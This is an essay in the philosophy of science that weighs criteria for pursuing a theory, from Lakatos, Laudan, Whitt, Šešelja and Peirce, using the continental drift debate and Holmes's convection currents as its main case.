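Lakatos calls the claims that members of a research programme will not give up its hard core. For Newtonians these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Around the core they build a protective belt of auxiliary hypotheses, which they are willing to change. Logic allows this because Newton's laws predict where a planet will appear only when combined with other assumptions, for example about the other bodies in the solar system and the bending of light in the atmosphere. If the planet is in the wrong place, at least one of the premises is false, but the observation does not show which.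 Newtonians decided beforehand to look for the fault in the added assumptions. They might even suppose that an unknown planet was pulling on the known one, and calculate where to find it.

A programme also has what Lakatos calls a positive heuristic, a rough plan for developing the belt. Newton began with one point-like planet circling a fixed sun. His own third law rules this out, since the planet must pull on the sun, so he let both revolve around their common centre of gravity. He then added more planets, gave the bodies size, set them spinning, and allowed the planets to attract one another. Observations prompted few of these changes. Newton knew that each model was false, and he knew roughly what would have to replace it. Researchers with such a plan can leave anomalies alone for years and still have plenty of work to do.

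People could protect any core forever in this way, so Lakatos tests how they revise the belt. A programme is progressive if the revisions predict new facts and researchers at least occasionally confirm one of the predictions. It is degenerating if the revisions explain only facts that were already known or that a rival programme discovered first. Lakatos also calls a programme degenerating when its new predictions come from unconnected patches rather than from its plan.

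Lakatos gives Halley's comet as a short example. Some people in Newton's time regarded comets as warnings from God, and Kepler had thought that they travel in straight lines and so never return. Using Newton's theory, Edmond Halley worked out that the comet of 1682 follows a closed orbit and would return some three-quarters of a century later. It did, after both Newton and Halley had died. Lakatos exaggerates when he says that Halley calculated the return to the minute, because Halley gave only an approximate date. But neither rival view of comets gave any reason to expect a return.

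### How long a programme may go on failing

Lakatos wanted critics to treat new programmes leniently, because a programme may need decades before one of its predictions succeeds. Kuhn replied that Lakatos owed his readers criteria they could use at the time. Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's test has practical force only with a time limit, since what looks like decline may be the start of a much longer advance. Lakatos reports that Feyerabend concluded that the standards were mere "verbal ornaments" without such a limit.

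One of Lakatos's own cases shows why any such limit is hard to set. In 1815 the English chemist William Prout claimed that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers, which suggested that atoms are built from hydrogen. But chlorine's measured weight was consistently about 35.5. Prout's supporters blamed impure samples and spent decades improving the methods of purification. In 1860 the Belgian chemist Jean Stas gave up and called the theory baseless, while Jean Charles Marignac answered that the remaining discrepancies might still be due to imperfect methods. William Crookes was still defending a version of the theory in 1886. A generation later, physicists in Ernest Rutherford's school recognised that atoms can be chemically identical and yet differ in weight, and ordinary chlorine turned out to be a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. Any limit short enough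 to help Stas decide would have expired before this discovery.

Lakatos admits in a footnote that he has tidied this history, and that Prout himself denied that there were any anomalies. The solution also came from research on radioactivity, not from purifying chlorine ever more carefully. So the case supports Feyerabend's point that decline is hard to recognise, but it doesn't show that the chemists who persisted were spending their time well.

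In his reply, Lakatos separates judging a programme's record from advising people what to do. A scientist may stay with a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, and even afterwards, provided that she does not deny its poor record. He writes that it is "perfectly rational to play a risky game" but irrational to deceive oneself about the risk. He wants the scores of rival programmes displayed publicly at all times.

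He then limits much of this freedom. He says people can mostly persist only in private, because journals should reject their papers and research foundations should refuse them money. Journals should reject the papers because they will tend to repeat old positions or explain away contrary evidence by adjusting their wording. He grants that such decisions will be controversial, will require common sense, and must be open to appeal.

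This gives the test practical consequences, but editors and funders must then decide how long to wait before judging a programme. A foundation that followed Lakatos would support budding programmes and drop degenerating ones, but both may lack a successful prediction in their early decades. Refusing money can also help keep a programme's record poor. A theorist might continue without funding, but du Toit could not have compared the rocks of two continents unless someone had paid for the voyage.

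### Laudan's rate of progress

Larry Laudan measures growth by the problems that researchers solve, whether or not they predict anything new. His unit is the research tradition, which resembles Lakatos's programme but has no sharp line between core and belt. Laudan distinguishes empirical problems, about facts, from conceptual ones, such as a clash with accepted physics. He also uses "anomaly" more narrowly than this report does. As *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* explains, he calls an empirical problem anomalous for a theory only if another theory has solved it, and he calls a problem that no theory has solved "unsolved".

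Laudan compares theories by the total number of significant problems they have solved when deciding which to accept, but compares traditions by how fast they are solving new ones when deciding which to pursue. Suppose an old tradition has solved two hundred problems and adds two a year, while a new one has solved ten in two years. The old one has the higher total, but the new one is progressing faster, at five a year. According to Fischer, Laudan holds that "it is always rational to pursue" a tradition with a higher rate of progress than its rivals.

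Laudan's example is John Dalton's atomic theory of the early nineteenth century. Chemists had spent a century developing the theory of elective affinities, which held that elements bond more readily with some partners than with others, and they could explain many reactions with it. Dalton's theory had serious problems, but it implied that substances combine in fixed proportions and in whole-number multiples of them. Carbon, for instance, forms two common oxides, and for the same weight of carbon one contains twice as much oxygen as the other. Chemists could use such proportions to work out the relative weights of atoms, which gave them a long series of solvable problems. On Laudan's view, a chemist could reasonably have accepted the affinity theory while working on Dalton's.

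Fischer thinks the rule makes some sense, because research that is advancing quickly tends to raise new questions, and some of the easier ones may still be open to a newcomer. Where research has made no progress for a long time, others have probably already answered the easier questions.

Laudan's rule is weaker than it may look, though. Von Eckardt (1990) criticises it in *Some Remarks on Laudan's Theory of Scientific Rationality*, with cognitive science as her main case. As she states the rule, if a tradition has a higher rate of progress than any rival, it is rational to pursue it. This implies nothing about a tradition with a lower rate. Read strictly, the rule permits scientists to pursue the leading tradition, but gives them no more help than Lakatos does in deciding when to abandon one.

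Rate of progress also fails as a criterion for new theories, where Laudan most needed it. He introduced pursuit to explain how scientists can reasonably work on such theories, but a theory has no rate of progress until somebody has worked on it, so the first people to take up atomism must have had some other reason.

Fischer adds an example from particle physics. Since discovering the Higgs boson in 2012, physicists have searched for further new particles without a conclusive finding. Their rate of progress over those years is low, but the same research looks highly successful when measured from the start of the twentieth century to 2012, and Laudan does not specify which period to use. Physicists who want a new collider also propose to search at energies that nobody has been able to reach, so past failure at lower energies is a doubtful guide to what they would find.

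The rate at which a tradition solves problems also depends on how many people work in it. If a hundred scientists in one tradition solve ten problems a year and two scientists in another solve one, the first tradition has ten times the rate, but each person in the second solves five times as many. The rate per person corrects for the difference in numbers, but it can still mislead, because the two scientists may be unusually able or may have picked the easiest questions. Neither figure directly shows how much one more person would add, which is what a scientist deciding where to work next wants to know.

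### McMullin and Whitt on signs of promise

In 1976, Ernan McMullin distinguished between a theory's proven fertility and its untested fertility. Proven fertility is what scientists have already achieved with the theory, including how they have dealt with its anomalies, and McMullin considers it relevant to acceptance. Untested fertility is the theory's potential for further research, meaning its chances of leading to interesting extensions, solving outstanding problems, uniting separate fields or opening new ones. Counting past solutions does not measure this potential. Fischer objects that McMullin does not explain what this potential is or how to detect it, and that he separates past and future too sharply, since a good record is some evidence of future success.

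Laurie Anne Whitt combined the two approaches in 1992. Her historical signs of promise come from a theory's record. Scientists may have refined its concepts and connected them with ideas from other fields, or used it to solve more problems, and solve them more accurately, without ad hoc repairs. Her formal signs are features that a theory has now, so they can help in judging one that has no record. She discusses analogies and experimental strategies in detail.

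According to Whitt, a useful analogy starts from something scientists understand well and have good reason to believe, maps exactly onto the new subject, and leaves some similarities unexplored. Rutherford could compare the atom to the solar system because astronomers understood the solar system, the nucleus corresponded to the sun and the electrons to planets, and physicists did not yet know how far the similarity went. Once scientists have explored all the similarities, the analogy no longer indicates promise.

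Her example of an experimental strategy is Dalton's assumption that compounds are as simple as possible. It led him to put one hydrogen atom in a molecule of water instead of two, and so to get the relative weight of oxygen wrong. But it let chemists turn measured proportions into atomic weights, which they could compare and correct. A new instrument or procedure can also be a sign of promise.

Whitt can therefore answer the complaint that new theories lack a record. But she does not weight the signs on her list, so two people can agree on all of them and still disagree about whether to pursue a theory. Later philosophers have developed the forward-looking half of her account, for instance by considering a theory's potential coherence.

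### Drift from 1915 to 1930

Frankel applied Lakatos's method to drift at length in *The career of continental drift theory* (1979). He preferred it to Kuhn's account because geologists did not all share one paradigm. In *The Non-Kuhnian Nature of the Recent Revolution in the Earth Sciences* (1981), he also argued against the idea that geologists before the 1960s had no paradigm and merely argued about which school to follow. In his view, several programmes competed and solved problems.

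He identifies three programmes, whose hard cores were the central claims of contraction, permanence and drift. Critics have called the division somewhat arbitrary, because contraction and permanence did not conflict and Dana believed in both.

Most of Wegener's evidence counts for little on Lakatos's test, because others had already found the matching fossils, folded mountains and glacial beds. His clearest new prediction was that astronomers would see Greenland moving away from Europe, and the longitude campaign that ended in 1933 did not confirm it. Du Toit had another chance to find something new in 1923, when he compared South America with South Africa, and he came back convinced that the rocks matched. But a believer in a sunken Gondwanaland would also have expected matching rocks.

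Whether drift was progressive in 1920 therefore depends partly on the definition of a new fact, which philosophers were still disputing sixty years later. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* reports Frankel's definition, on which a fact is novel for a hypothesis if members of the same programme have not already used a similar fact to support a hypothesis about the same problem. Richard Nunan objected in 1984 that Wegener's evidence passes this test, so drift would have been making novel predictions from the start. Nunan requires instead that nobody has used the fact to support a hypothesis in a rival programme, and that no such hypothesis readily explains it. The shared fossils would fail Nunan's test because land bridges explained them, but the ancient ice in India would seem to pass.

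The Squantum Tillite, a supposed glacial deposit near Boston, shows how hard it was to tell the two kinds of revision apart. Köppen and Wegener disputed what geologists said about it, much as Newtonians had repeatedly questioned an observation instead of their laws, and Lakatos admired the Newtonians for doing so. The defence had a consequence that others could check, and it proved correct, but in 1924 nobody could distinguish it from an excuse.

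The mechanism problem had a similar ambiguity. Frankel places the cause of the movement in drift's hard core. Since Wegener, Joly and Holmes proposed different causes, he concludes that members of a programme do sometimes change its core, and that Lakatos was wrong to deny it. One could just as well place the cause in the protective belt. Wegener had proposed flight from the poles only tentatively, which suggests he was ready to replace it with something better. Jeffreys damaged something essential to the programme if the cause belongs to the core, but refuted only one replaceable hypothesis if it belongs to the belt. A geologist therefore has to decide how seriously to take the mechanism problem before she can sort the claims in Lakatos's way, so the sorting can't help her decide.

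The rival programmes were not doing well on this test either, because contractionists and permanentists were mostly revising their theories to cope with known problems. Lakatos asks for leniency towards new programmes, and drift was the newest, so his approach supports at least some work on it in the 1920s. He could also fairly have pointed out that drift's boldest prediction had not yet succeeded.

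Drift would have scored high under Laudan's rule at first. Between 1912 and 1924 Wegener and Köppen offered solutions to several problems, including the matching coastlines and the southern glaciation. Their supporters added fewer in the later 1920s, so the score depends on the period chosen. Drift also created a large conceptual problem because it conflicted with the accepted physics of the Earth's interior, and Laudan offers no agreed way to weigh that problem against several empirical successes.

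The rate for fixism is no easier to establish. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* also reports the view of Jean-Claude Mareschal, who explains the rejection of drift by the extreme success of fixist research. American geologists were certainly solving problems quickly as they mapped strata and predicted gravity. But much of that work would have gone just as well if continents moved, so it is unclear why fixism should get the credit for it.

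Whitt's signs favour some kinds of work on drift over others. Wegener compared his reconstruction with fitting together a torn newspaper by its edges and then checking whether the lines of print run across. This analogy is familiar and maps clearly onto coastlines and strata. It also left geologists much to check, because large areas on both sides of the South Atlantic were still poorly mapped in the 1920s. The comparison of continents with floating icebergs was less helpful for explaining horizontal movement. Water has no strength against a slow push, and Jeffreys and Holmes disagreed about whether mantle rock has any. A field geologist therefore had better reason to take up drift than a physicist who had only the iceberg analogy.

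### Drift from 1930 to 1950

After 1930 the drift programme made little progress. Holmes's currents replaced forces that were known to be too weak, and nobody could yet check what the currents implied about the deep Earth or the ocean floor. Du Toit's 1937 book brought together existing evidence, which was valuable but is not what Lakatos means by progress. Without new successful predictions, the programme was at best stagnating. The fixists made little progress either. Schuchert and Willis introduced their isthmuses to explain fossils that were already known, which is close to a textbook case of degeneration. If the test is whether one programme was overtaking the other, it gives no clear answer for these twenty years.

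A research foundation that followed Lakatos in 1945 could have refused to fund work on drift. The evidence that revived the theory began to arrive within about ten years, but a refusal might not have stopped that evidence from being found. Keith Runcorn's group, one of the British groups that measured the magnetism of old rocks, at first tried to show that the Earth's pole had wandered while the continents stayed in place, according to *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution*. The group did not need a grant for drift, but it did need somebody to have kept the idea in circulation so that it could recognise what its measurements meant.

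Laudan's rate of progress was also low for drift in this period, but few people were working on the theory, so we would expect a low rate whatever its merits. If geologists had used that rate to decide what to work on, they would have avoided drift and the rate would have stayed low. Calculating the rate per researcher would not be reliable either, because there were only a handful, such as Holmes and du Toit, and they differed from their colleagues in much more than their choice of topic.

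Whitt's attention to instruments is a better guide here than a count of past successes. Physicists had long known that cooling lava becomes weakly magnetised in the direction of the Earth's field, so rocks can preserve evidence of the latitude at which they formed. In the early 1950s they acquired magnetometers sensitive enough to measure this magnetism in many more rocks. A geologist who knew both facts had a new reason to take up drift before anyone had published a result in its favour.

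## The case for judging a programme by its potential and its plan for the unsolved problems

Drift's record in 1930 was short and open to dispute, so a geologist could not have decided much from it alone. She could also have asked how good the theory might become if developed, and whether its supporters knew how to work on the problems it could not yet solve. In her doctoral thesis at Ghent University, *Epistemic Evaluation in the Context of Pursuit and in the Argumentative Approach*, Šešelja bases her account of pursuit on these two questions. She developed its criteria with the philosopher Christian Straßer and applied them to drift in a 2012 article with her supervisor, Erik Weber.

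### Actual and potential coherence

Šešelja and Straßer start from the American philosopher Laurence BonJour, who held that beliefs are justified by how well they fit together rather than by a foundation that nobody can doubt. He called this fit coherence and judged it in three ways.

Consistent beliefs do not contradict one another. BonJour adds a weaker, probabilistic requirement, which people break when they believe something and also believe that it is extremely improbable. Inferential density is the number and strength of the connections by which some beliefs support others, and it is low if the beliefs fall into separate groups with little to do with each other. Explanatory power falls with every anomaly, which is BonJour's word for a fact, usually a recurring one, that the beliefs include but cannot explain.

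Šešelja adapts these standards to scientific theories. Scientists can work with a model they do not believe, so the standards have to apply to sets of claims as well as to beliefs. A theory also has to fit other established theories, so Šešelja divides both consistency and density into an internal part, within the theory, and an external part, between the theory and the established ones.

Drift had low actual coherence in the 1920s, partly because the mechanism problem counted against it in two ways. Wegener claimed that continents move but could not explain why, which is an anomaly in BonJour's sense. His claim also lacked external consistency, because it conflicted with what physicists believed about the Earth's interior. By this standard, geologists had good grounds for not accepting drift.

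Šešelja and Straßer judge whether a theory is worth pursuing by its potential coherence, meaning how consistent, connected and explanatory it could become if people developed it. They compare a new theory to a painter's first sketch of a landscape, which cannot compete with finished pictures but may already have strengths that make it promising.

The criteria depend on features a theory already has, since otherwise any theory could qualify on the grounds that it would be coherent if somebody removed its faults. As Fischer explains them, a theory has potential explanatory power if it can explain certain benchmark problems in a new way and deal with phenomena that its established rivals have trouble explaining. It has potential inferential density if most of its inferences rely on a few core hypotheses and it connects with other fields. Potential consistency is a matter of degree, so a theory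 may contradict accepted knowledge and still be worth pursuing, though it is more promising if the two are likely to end up in agreement.

Šešelja argues that even scientists with a good accepted theory have reason to care about alternatives. The best theories sometimes fail, and scientists can only fall back on an alternative if somebody has already done the long work of developing it. She draws on the Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath, who compared scientists to sailors rebuilding their ship at sea because they can never put into dry dock, and adds that such sailors would be wise to have a second ship. On this view, a theory can be worth some effort as a reserve even if it never replaces the accepted one.

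The benefit therefore goes mainly to the profession. In *The rationality of scientific reasoning in the context of pursuit*, Šešelja, Kosolosky and Straßer propose a general pattern for claims about what is worth pursuing: it is rational for someone to pursue something if and only if doing so serves a given set of goals. The answer can therefore change with the person, the object and the goals. In her work on drift, Šešelja considers whether the whole scientific community should pursue a theory, with knowledge and understanding as the goals. She also objects that Laudan's rate of progress can pick out only one tradition at a time, when several may deserve work at once.

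### A plan for the unsolved problems

Potential coherence does not fully deal with anomalies. A theory may have excellent prospects if its worst problem were solved, but its supporters may have no idea how to solve it. Šešelja and Straßer therefore add a criterion that BonJour did not have, which they call programmatic character. A theory has programmatic character if it belongs to a framework of ideas and methods that lets research continue "in spite of the encountered problems, and towards their systematic resolution" (quoted in Fischer).

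This changes what a critic of a new theory has to show. Jeffreys could argue against accepting drift by showing only that no known force was strong enough to move continents. To argue against pursuing it on these grounds, he would have had to show that geologists and physicists had no sensible way of looking for a stronger force or of finding out whether the mantle could yield to one.

Lakatos's positive heuristic resembles programmatic character, since it is also a plan that gives researchers work to do while anomalies remain. But Lakatos judges a programme by whether its plan eventually yields successful predictions. A theory can have programmatic character before it has any successes, so it can guide the first researchers who must decide whether to pursue the theory.

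### Drift on each criterion

Šešelja and Weber argued that drift met these criteria in the early twentieth century. According to Fischer, they credited it with potential explanatory power because it could account for the fossils that distant continents share and the matching structures along their coasts. They could have emphasized the southern glaciation more, since the fixists had particular trouble explaining it.

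All these explanations came from the single claim that the continents were once together and have moved apart, so drift had a high potential internal density. By contrast, each of the isthmuses proposed by Schuchert and Willis was a separate assumption, and a geologist could infer nothing about an isthmus between Africa and India from one between Africa and Brazil.

Šešelja and Weber also gave drift credit for external density, because it connected geology with physics and seismology. Drift earned this credit even though those fields produced the worst objections to it, because density measures whether a theory bears on neighbouring fields, while agreement with them counts towards consistency. Physics can neither contradict nor support a theory that has no connection to it. The connections that raised drift's density also lowered its consistency, and the criteria do not specify how much of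 one makes up for a lack of the other.

How consistent drift could become depended on whether its supporters could reconcile moving continents with physics. They could drop Wegener's two forces, and Holmes had already given a reason to doubt that the mantle was too stiff for any version of the theory. A geologist in 1930 could not know whether a reconciliation was possible, but nobody had ruled it out.

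The thesis treats both the mechanism problem and the conflict with seismology under the remaining heading, programmatic character. Šešelja finds that drift's plan for solving both problems improved during the 1920s, and that its plan for the mechanism improved again in the 1930s. She concludes that one could justify work on drift in those decades entirely by its value to the geological community, without appealing to the ambitions or tastes of individual geologists. Weber and Šešelja (2020) also conclude, in *In Defence of Rationalist Accounts of the Continental Drift Debate*, that the theoretical objections were an obstacle to accepting Wegener's theory, but that it was still worth pursuing.

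### Holmes's convection currents

Arthur Holmes made most of the progress on the mechanism problem. He thought that radioactivity in the mantle produced more heat than could leak out through solid rock, so the mantle would have grown steadily hotter unless something else carried the heat away. If mantle rock can flow, even extremely slowly, convection will do this. Hot rock expands, becomes lighter than its surroundings and rises, then cools near the top and sinks again.

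Holmes expected the currents to rise under continents. Continental rock is richer in radioactive elements than the ocean floor, so it adds heat and acts as a blanket over the mantle below. When a rising current reached the base of a continent, it would spread out in opposite directions and pull on the continent from underneath until it stretched and split. The currents would then carry the two halves apart, and a new ocean would open between them.

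In front of each half, the current would meet another coming from beneath the old ocean, and both would turn downwards. Holmes thought that the ocean floor there would be squeezed until its basalt changed into eclogite, a denser rock, which would sink into the mantle. The continent could advance without cutting through the ocean floor because the floor ahead of it would be sinking. Its front edge would crumple into mountains where the currents met. Holmes's version therefore avoided Longwell and Bowie's objection that Wegener's ocean floor had to be strong and weak at once.

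A rough calculation with modern values shows that this cause is much stronger than Wegener's. The yielding layer is again 100 kilometres thick, with a viscosity of 10²¹ pascal-seconds. Driving a continent over it at five centimetres a year takes about 16 million pascals, roughly thirty thousand times what flight from the poles can supply. A column of mantle rock 500 kilometres tall and 100 degrees hotter than the rock around it is lighter by about ten kilograms per cubic metre, which produces a pressure difference of about 50 million pascals over its whole height. Modest differences in temperature can therefore produce forces of the right size.

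Holmes had not solved the mechanism problem, because nobody had detected the currents he proposed, and he had designed them partly to produce the movements that drift required. He warned in his paper that speculative ideas made to fit the requirements have no scientific value until independent evidence supports them. Weber and Šešelja also say that his model was tentative and had too little evidence to justify accepting the theory of drift. *Philosophical Interpretations of the Plate Tectonics Revolution* reports that the model did not convince drift's opponents.

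It did give geologists and physicists questions they could work on, such as how much radioactive heat the mantle produces, whether rock flows or only bends under a small, steady load, and how viscous it is. Physicists could estimate the viscosity from the slow rise of Scandinavia, since the land recovers faster if the rock beneath it flows more easily. In 1935 the American geophysicist Norman Haskell used this method and got a viscosity close to today's figure. A few years earlier, the Dutch geophysicist Felix Vening Meinesz had concluded from expeditions at sea that uneven heating inside the Earth would inevitably cause convection.

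These results weakened the claim that the Earth's interior made drift impossible. They did not show that continents move, since currents might circulate in the mantle without carrying anything along. They also do not meet Lakatos's demand for confirmed predictions, which is why the programme looks stagnant in the 1930s by his test and better by Šešelja's.

Weber and Šešelja's remarks about Holmes leave it unclear how much of a plan a theory needs. They hold that Wegener's own account was worth pursuing despite the objections, but they also write that Holmes's model "made the theory worthy of pursuit", which seems to imply that it wasn't already. Perhaps they mean that Holmes's version was worth pursuing in its own right, or that drift met a low standard in 1915 and a higher one by 1930. The natural solution would be to treat worthiness of pursuit as a matter of degree, since the criteria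 for it already are. A theory might then deserve anything from a few people's time to a laboratory, depending on how detailed its plan is.

### Whether the criteria let in too much

These criteria would be of little use if every unpopular theory passed them, and Mantovani's expanding Earth is a good test. Like drift, it explained matching coastlines and shared fossils with a single claim, so its explanatory power and internal density looked promising. But it conflicted badly with physics, and for a long time its supporters had no good idea what could make a planet swell, so in the 1920s it would have failed for lack of a plan.

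The verdict is less clear a generation later. In 1937 the physicist Paul Dirac suggested that gravity might be growing weaker over time, and some physicists and geologists later used this idea to explain how the Earth could expand. They could try to measure the weakening, so expansion now had something like a programmatic character. Expansion still turned out to be wrong. The criteria are meant to pick out theories that deserve a try, and some of those will fail, so this is not a serious objection to them. But drift's success does not prove that a theory that meets the criteria is likely to succeed.

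Fischer also asks whether programmatic character counts as an epistemic reason, one that concerns knowledge, in Šešelja and Straßer's sense. They wanted one theory of justification to cover both acceptance and pursuit. The potential versions of consistency, density and explanatory power each have a counterpart in BonJour's account, but programmatic character does not. They had to add it to explain how a theory with serious incoherence could be worth pursuing.

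He finds a possible answer in the philosopher Will Fleisher's "inquisitive reasons", which favour a line of work because it promotes successful inquiry and need not be evidence that the theory is true. Ease of testing is one such reason, because a test is informative whatever its result. Fleisher wants to exclude trivial reasons, such as a scientist's preference for the laboratory nearer to a good sandwich shop, even if the sandwiches make her more productive. Holmes's questions about the mantle are clearly inquisitive reasons. The objection matters if one wants a unified theory of justification, but a physicist doesn't need one to choose her next project.

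Fischer also worries that the criteria conflict. If a theory's core hypotheses depend closely on one another, its supporters have little room to change one of them to solve a problem. Drift largely avoided this problem, because the claim that continents had moved did not depend on any one account of what moved them. Chamberlin disliked this looseness in Wegener's theory, but it meant that geologists could replace flight from the poles with convection and keep everything they had said about fossils and ice.

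Fischer's example from particle physics is more troubling. Many physicists follow a principle called naturalness, which holds that the basic quantities of a good theory should not need extremely fine adjustment. The Standard Model, the accepted theory of the known particles, seems to break this rule, because the mass of the Higgs boson is far smaller than one would expect unless several large contributions to it cancel almost exactly. Supersymmetry, a proposed extension of the Standard Model, gives every known particle a partner whose contribution would produce this cancellation. Naturalness therefore gave physicists a reason to work on supersymmetry, which in turn explained why the Standard Model looked unnatural.

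The two ideas fit together very well, so they score high on potential coherence, and supporters took the fit as a further reason to pursue supersymmetry. Fischer reports that critics consider this unhealthy, because the principle has shaky foundations and experiments have repeatedly failed to confirm the theory. Each idea makes the other seem stronger, and we cannot tell from coherence alone whether that support is real.

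Drift and convection could have been used to support each other in the same way. Supporters could say that the currents explain why continents move, and that the continents' movement shows the currents exist. This reasoning avoided being circular because each idea also had some independent support. The traces of ice in India were there whatever the mantle was doing, and radioactive heat had to escape whether or not continents moved. The case for the isthmuses was closer to circular, since they had no support apart from the fossils. Anyone who uses these criteria should therefore ask what reason there is to believe each part of a programme if the other parts are false.

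### Pellegrini's objection and the survey of 1978

Šešelja and Weber treat the drift debate as one in which reasons mattered. Pellegrini (2019), in *Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, thinks such accounts miss most of what happened. He defines a style of thought as a broad pattern of reasoning that a social group shares and passes on through education, and that determines in advance which theories the group's members will find acceptable. He holds that fixism and mobilism were two such styles and had coexisted for centuries. The Flemish map-maker Abraham Ortelius wrote in 1596 that the Americas had been "torn away from Europe and Africa". On Pellegrini's account, mobilism won because mobilists gained university posts and taught the next generation, not because new evidence converted the fixists.

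The weakest part of his case links fixism to creationism and mobilism to the theory of evolution. Suess was a fixist, yet in his theory whole continents sank and sea floor became dry land. The fixists' land bridges also make most sense to someone who believes in evolution. If God had created each species where it now lives, nobody would need a bridge to explain why related reptiles are found in both Africa and India.

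Pellegrini's evidence about the scientists themselves deserves more attention. Jeffreys and others still opposed drift at a Royal Society symposium in 1964, and in 1972 Paul Wesson published a list of 74 objections to drift and plate tectonics. Peter Messeri found that those who accepted the theory in the late 1960s were mainly young scientists. Pellegrini relies most heavily on a survey of American professional geologists that Nitecki and three colleagues published in 1978. By his account, 22 per cent of respondents had accepted continental drift before 1961, and about 87 per cent accepted it by 1977. The survey also found that acceptance was relatively independent of how well respondents knew the literature.

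The figures give reason to doubt his explanation. If the 22 per cent is a share of the geologists working in 1961, none of them changed their minds, and every newcomer accepted drift, then newcomers would have had to make up 83 per cent of the profession by 1977 to bring acceptance to 87 per cent. If the 22 per cent is instead a share of everyone surveyed, newcomers would still have had to make up at least 65 per cent. Careers in geology last several decades, so either share seems too high for sixteen years, even in a growing profession. Many working geologists must have changed their minds or formed a view for the first time.

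Pellegrini cites the sociologist John Stewart, who found that only a couple of scientists seemed to change their position between earlier and later publications. But people who publish repeatedly on a controversy are likely to be the most committed to their positions. The early figure may also be too high if geologists were recalling in the 1970s what they had believed before 1961, because people like to remember having been right. In that case, even more of them changed their minds afterwards.

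It is harder to tell what the survey shows about evidence, because Pellegrini describes the results in two incompatible ways. In 2019 he wrote that recent converts and fierce opponents were "equally unaware of the new literature". Pellegrini (2022), in *About the Reaction to Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, describes both groups as equally well versed in it. If they were unaware of it, most converts were probably following colleagues or textbooks, which can be reasonable because few people can check the magnetism of the sea floor themselves. If they knew the literature well, they had read the same papers and disagreed about them, which would fit his argument better.

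He also reports that the geologists who knew the modern evidence best had all accepted drift before 1970, and he takes this to mean that evidence reinforces the belief of people who are already convinced. But the evidence could equally have persuaded the experts, and the others then followed. Much of it appeared between 1963 and 1968, so geologists who accepted drift before 1970 may well have done so because of it.

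In their 2020 reply, Weber and Šešelja distinguish crude from sophisticated rationalism. A crude rationalist says that geologists rejected Wegener because he had too little evidence and accepted drift once they had enough. Weber and Šešelja say that geologists rejected his theory mainly because it conflicted with accepted physics, and that in the 1960s they accepted Harry Hess's quite different version, sea-floor spreading. They add that a community can be biased and still make its main decisions for reasons to do with the research. *Alfred Wegeners theorie van continentendrift en haar rivalen* (2021) uses Laudan's concepts and similarly concludes that both the disagreement of 1915 to 1930 and the later consensus were rational.

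Pellegrini answered that this is still reductionist, because a philosopher compares two theories decades later, decides that one was better, and assumes that scientists accepted it for that reason without checking how they behaved. He is right that one has to check. For the early period, some of the evidence is in print. Four contributors to the American symposium raised geophysical objections to drift, so the conflict with physics was among the reasons that geologists themselves gave. Scientists' reasons in the 1960s are harder to check, but a mixture of new evidence, trust in experts and a younger profession probably explains more than any one of these alone.

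Pellegrini and his critics disagree about what caused geologists to change their minds. Their dispute doesn't settle whether drift was worth working on in 1930, because Šešelja's criteria concern what a community had reason to investigate before anyone knew the outcome. Even if every geologist had accepted drift in 1968 to please their superiors, Haskell's method of measuring the mantle's viscosity would have been just as useful in 1935. Pellegrini accepts much of this. He writes that he doesn't object to rationalist analysis of the theories themselves, only to its use to explain how a community behaved.

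His work does bear on how people would apply the criteria, because someone has to judge which explanations are significant, how serious a conflict with physics is, and whether a proposed line of research amounts to a plan. If training and loyalty shape those judgements as strongly as he believes, a committee of convinced fixists could have applied every criterion sincerely in 1930 and still given drift a low score. For a fairer assessment, a foundation would have needed at least one committee member who, like du Toit, had examined the rocks on both sides of the Atlantic.

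## The case for treating pursuit as a bet: probability, value and cost

A fair committee might still have decided in 1930 that drift was probably false, but that alone would not have been enough reason to refuse it money. Oil companies drill exploratory wells that they expect to be dry, because one producing well can pay for many dry ones. Some philosophers think scientists should choose their research in much the same way. On this view, whether a theory is worth pursuing depends on the chance that the work succeeds, the value of success, what the researchers would learn from failure, and the cost. The probability that the theory is true affects the chance of success, but it does not decide the question alone.

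### Peirce's economy of research

The idea goes back to Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), an American philosopher who spent much of his career measuring gravity for the United States Coast Survey. In 1879 he published a short note on the economy of research in one of the Survey's reports. *Charles Sanders Peirce's economy of research* (Wible, 1994) describes the note as an economic model for selecting research projects.

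Suppose a surveyor has a fixed budget and several quantities to measure. In *§23. Economy of Research*, Peirce argues that as knowledge becomes fuller and more precise, its value rises more and more slowly, while the cost of improving it rises faster and faster. The first measurements of a neglected quantity are therefore cheaper and more informative than the hundredth measurement of a familiar one. The surveyor does best by spending each extra dollar where it adds the most value.

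Peirce illustrates this in *§14. The Evaluation of Exactitude* with a comic survey by the American humorist John Phoenix. Phoenix measured one part of a route at great expense and to an absurd precision, but took a driver's guess for the other part, so the total length was no more accurate than the guess. Geologists in 1930 were in a similar position. They would probably have learned more by spending a little money on how rock behaves under small, lasting loads than by spending it on another fossil reptile shared by separate continents.

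Fischer reports that Alisa Bokulich and Matthew Brewer recently argued that Peirce's account was about which data to collect, not which theories to pursue. That is plausible, since Peirce worked on surveys, but he later applied the same reasoning to hypotheses. In the manuscript of *Lowell Lecture VIII* (1903, FromThePage), he complains that proposed hypotheses arrive in "an overwhelming flood", while testing each one takes a great deal of "time, energy, and money". He thought economy should decide which to test first, because putting a hypothesis on the list for testing "commits us to nothing".

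For Peirce, a hypothesis's likelihood mattered only insofar as it affected this calculation. Elsewhere in the manuscript on FromThePage, he imagines a man who claims he can turn lead into gold, and answers, "I haven't time to make gold." The evidence against the claim is so strong that the time needed to test it would be better spent elsewhere. But if a test takes almost no time, effort or money, even an unlikely hypothesis may deserve to go first. In *The Proper Treatment of Hypotheses* (1901), Peirce recommends starting with the simplest hypothesis partly for this reason. People can easily work out what it implies and compare that with observation, so they can reject it with little effort if it is wrong.

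Wegener's claim about Greenland was easy to test, because surveyors needed only a few years to check the speed he gave. The isthmuses that Schuchert and Willis proposed were harder to test because, if they had ever existed, they were at the bottom of the ocean.

Peirce also used his method when he applied to the Carnegie Institution for funding. His July 1902 application, which Cover Pages reproduces, has separate headings for the usefulness of the proposed work, the labour and expense, the probability that he would complete it, and the probable net cost to the Institution. The Institution rejected his application, though two decades later it paid for du Toit's voyage.

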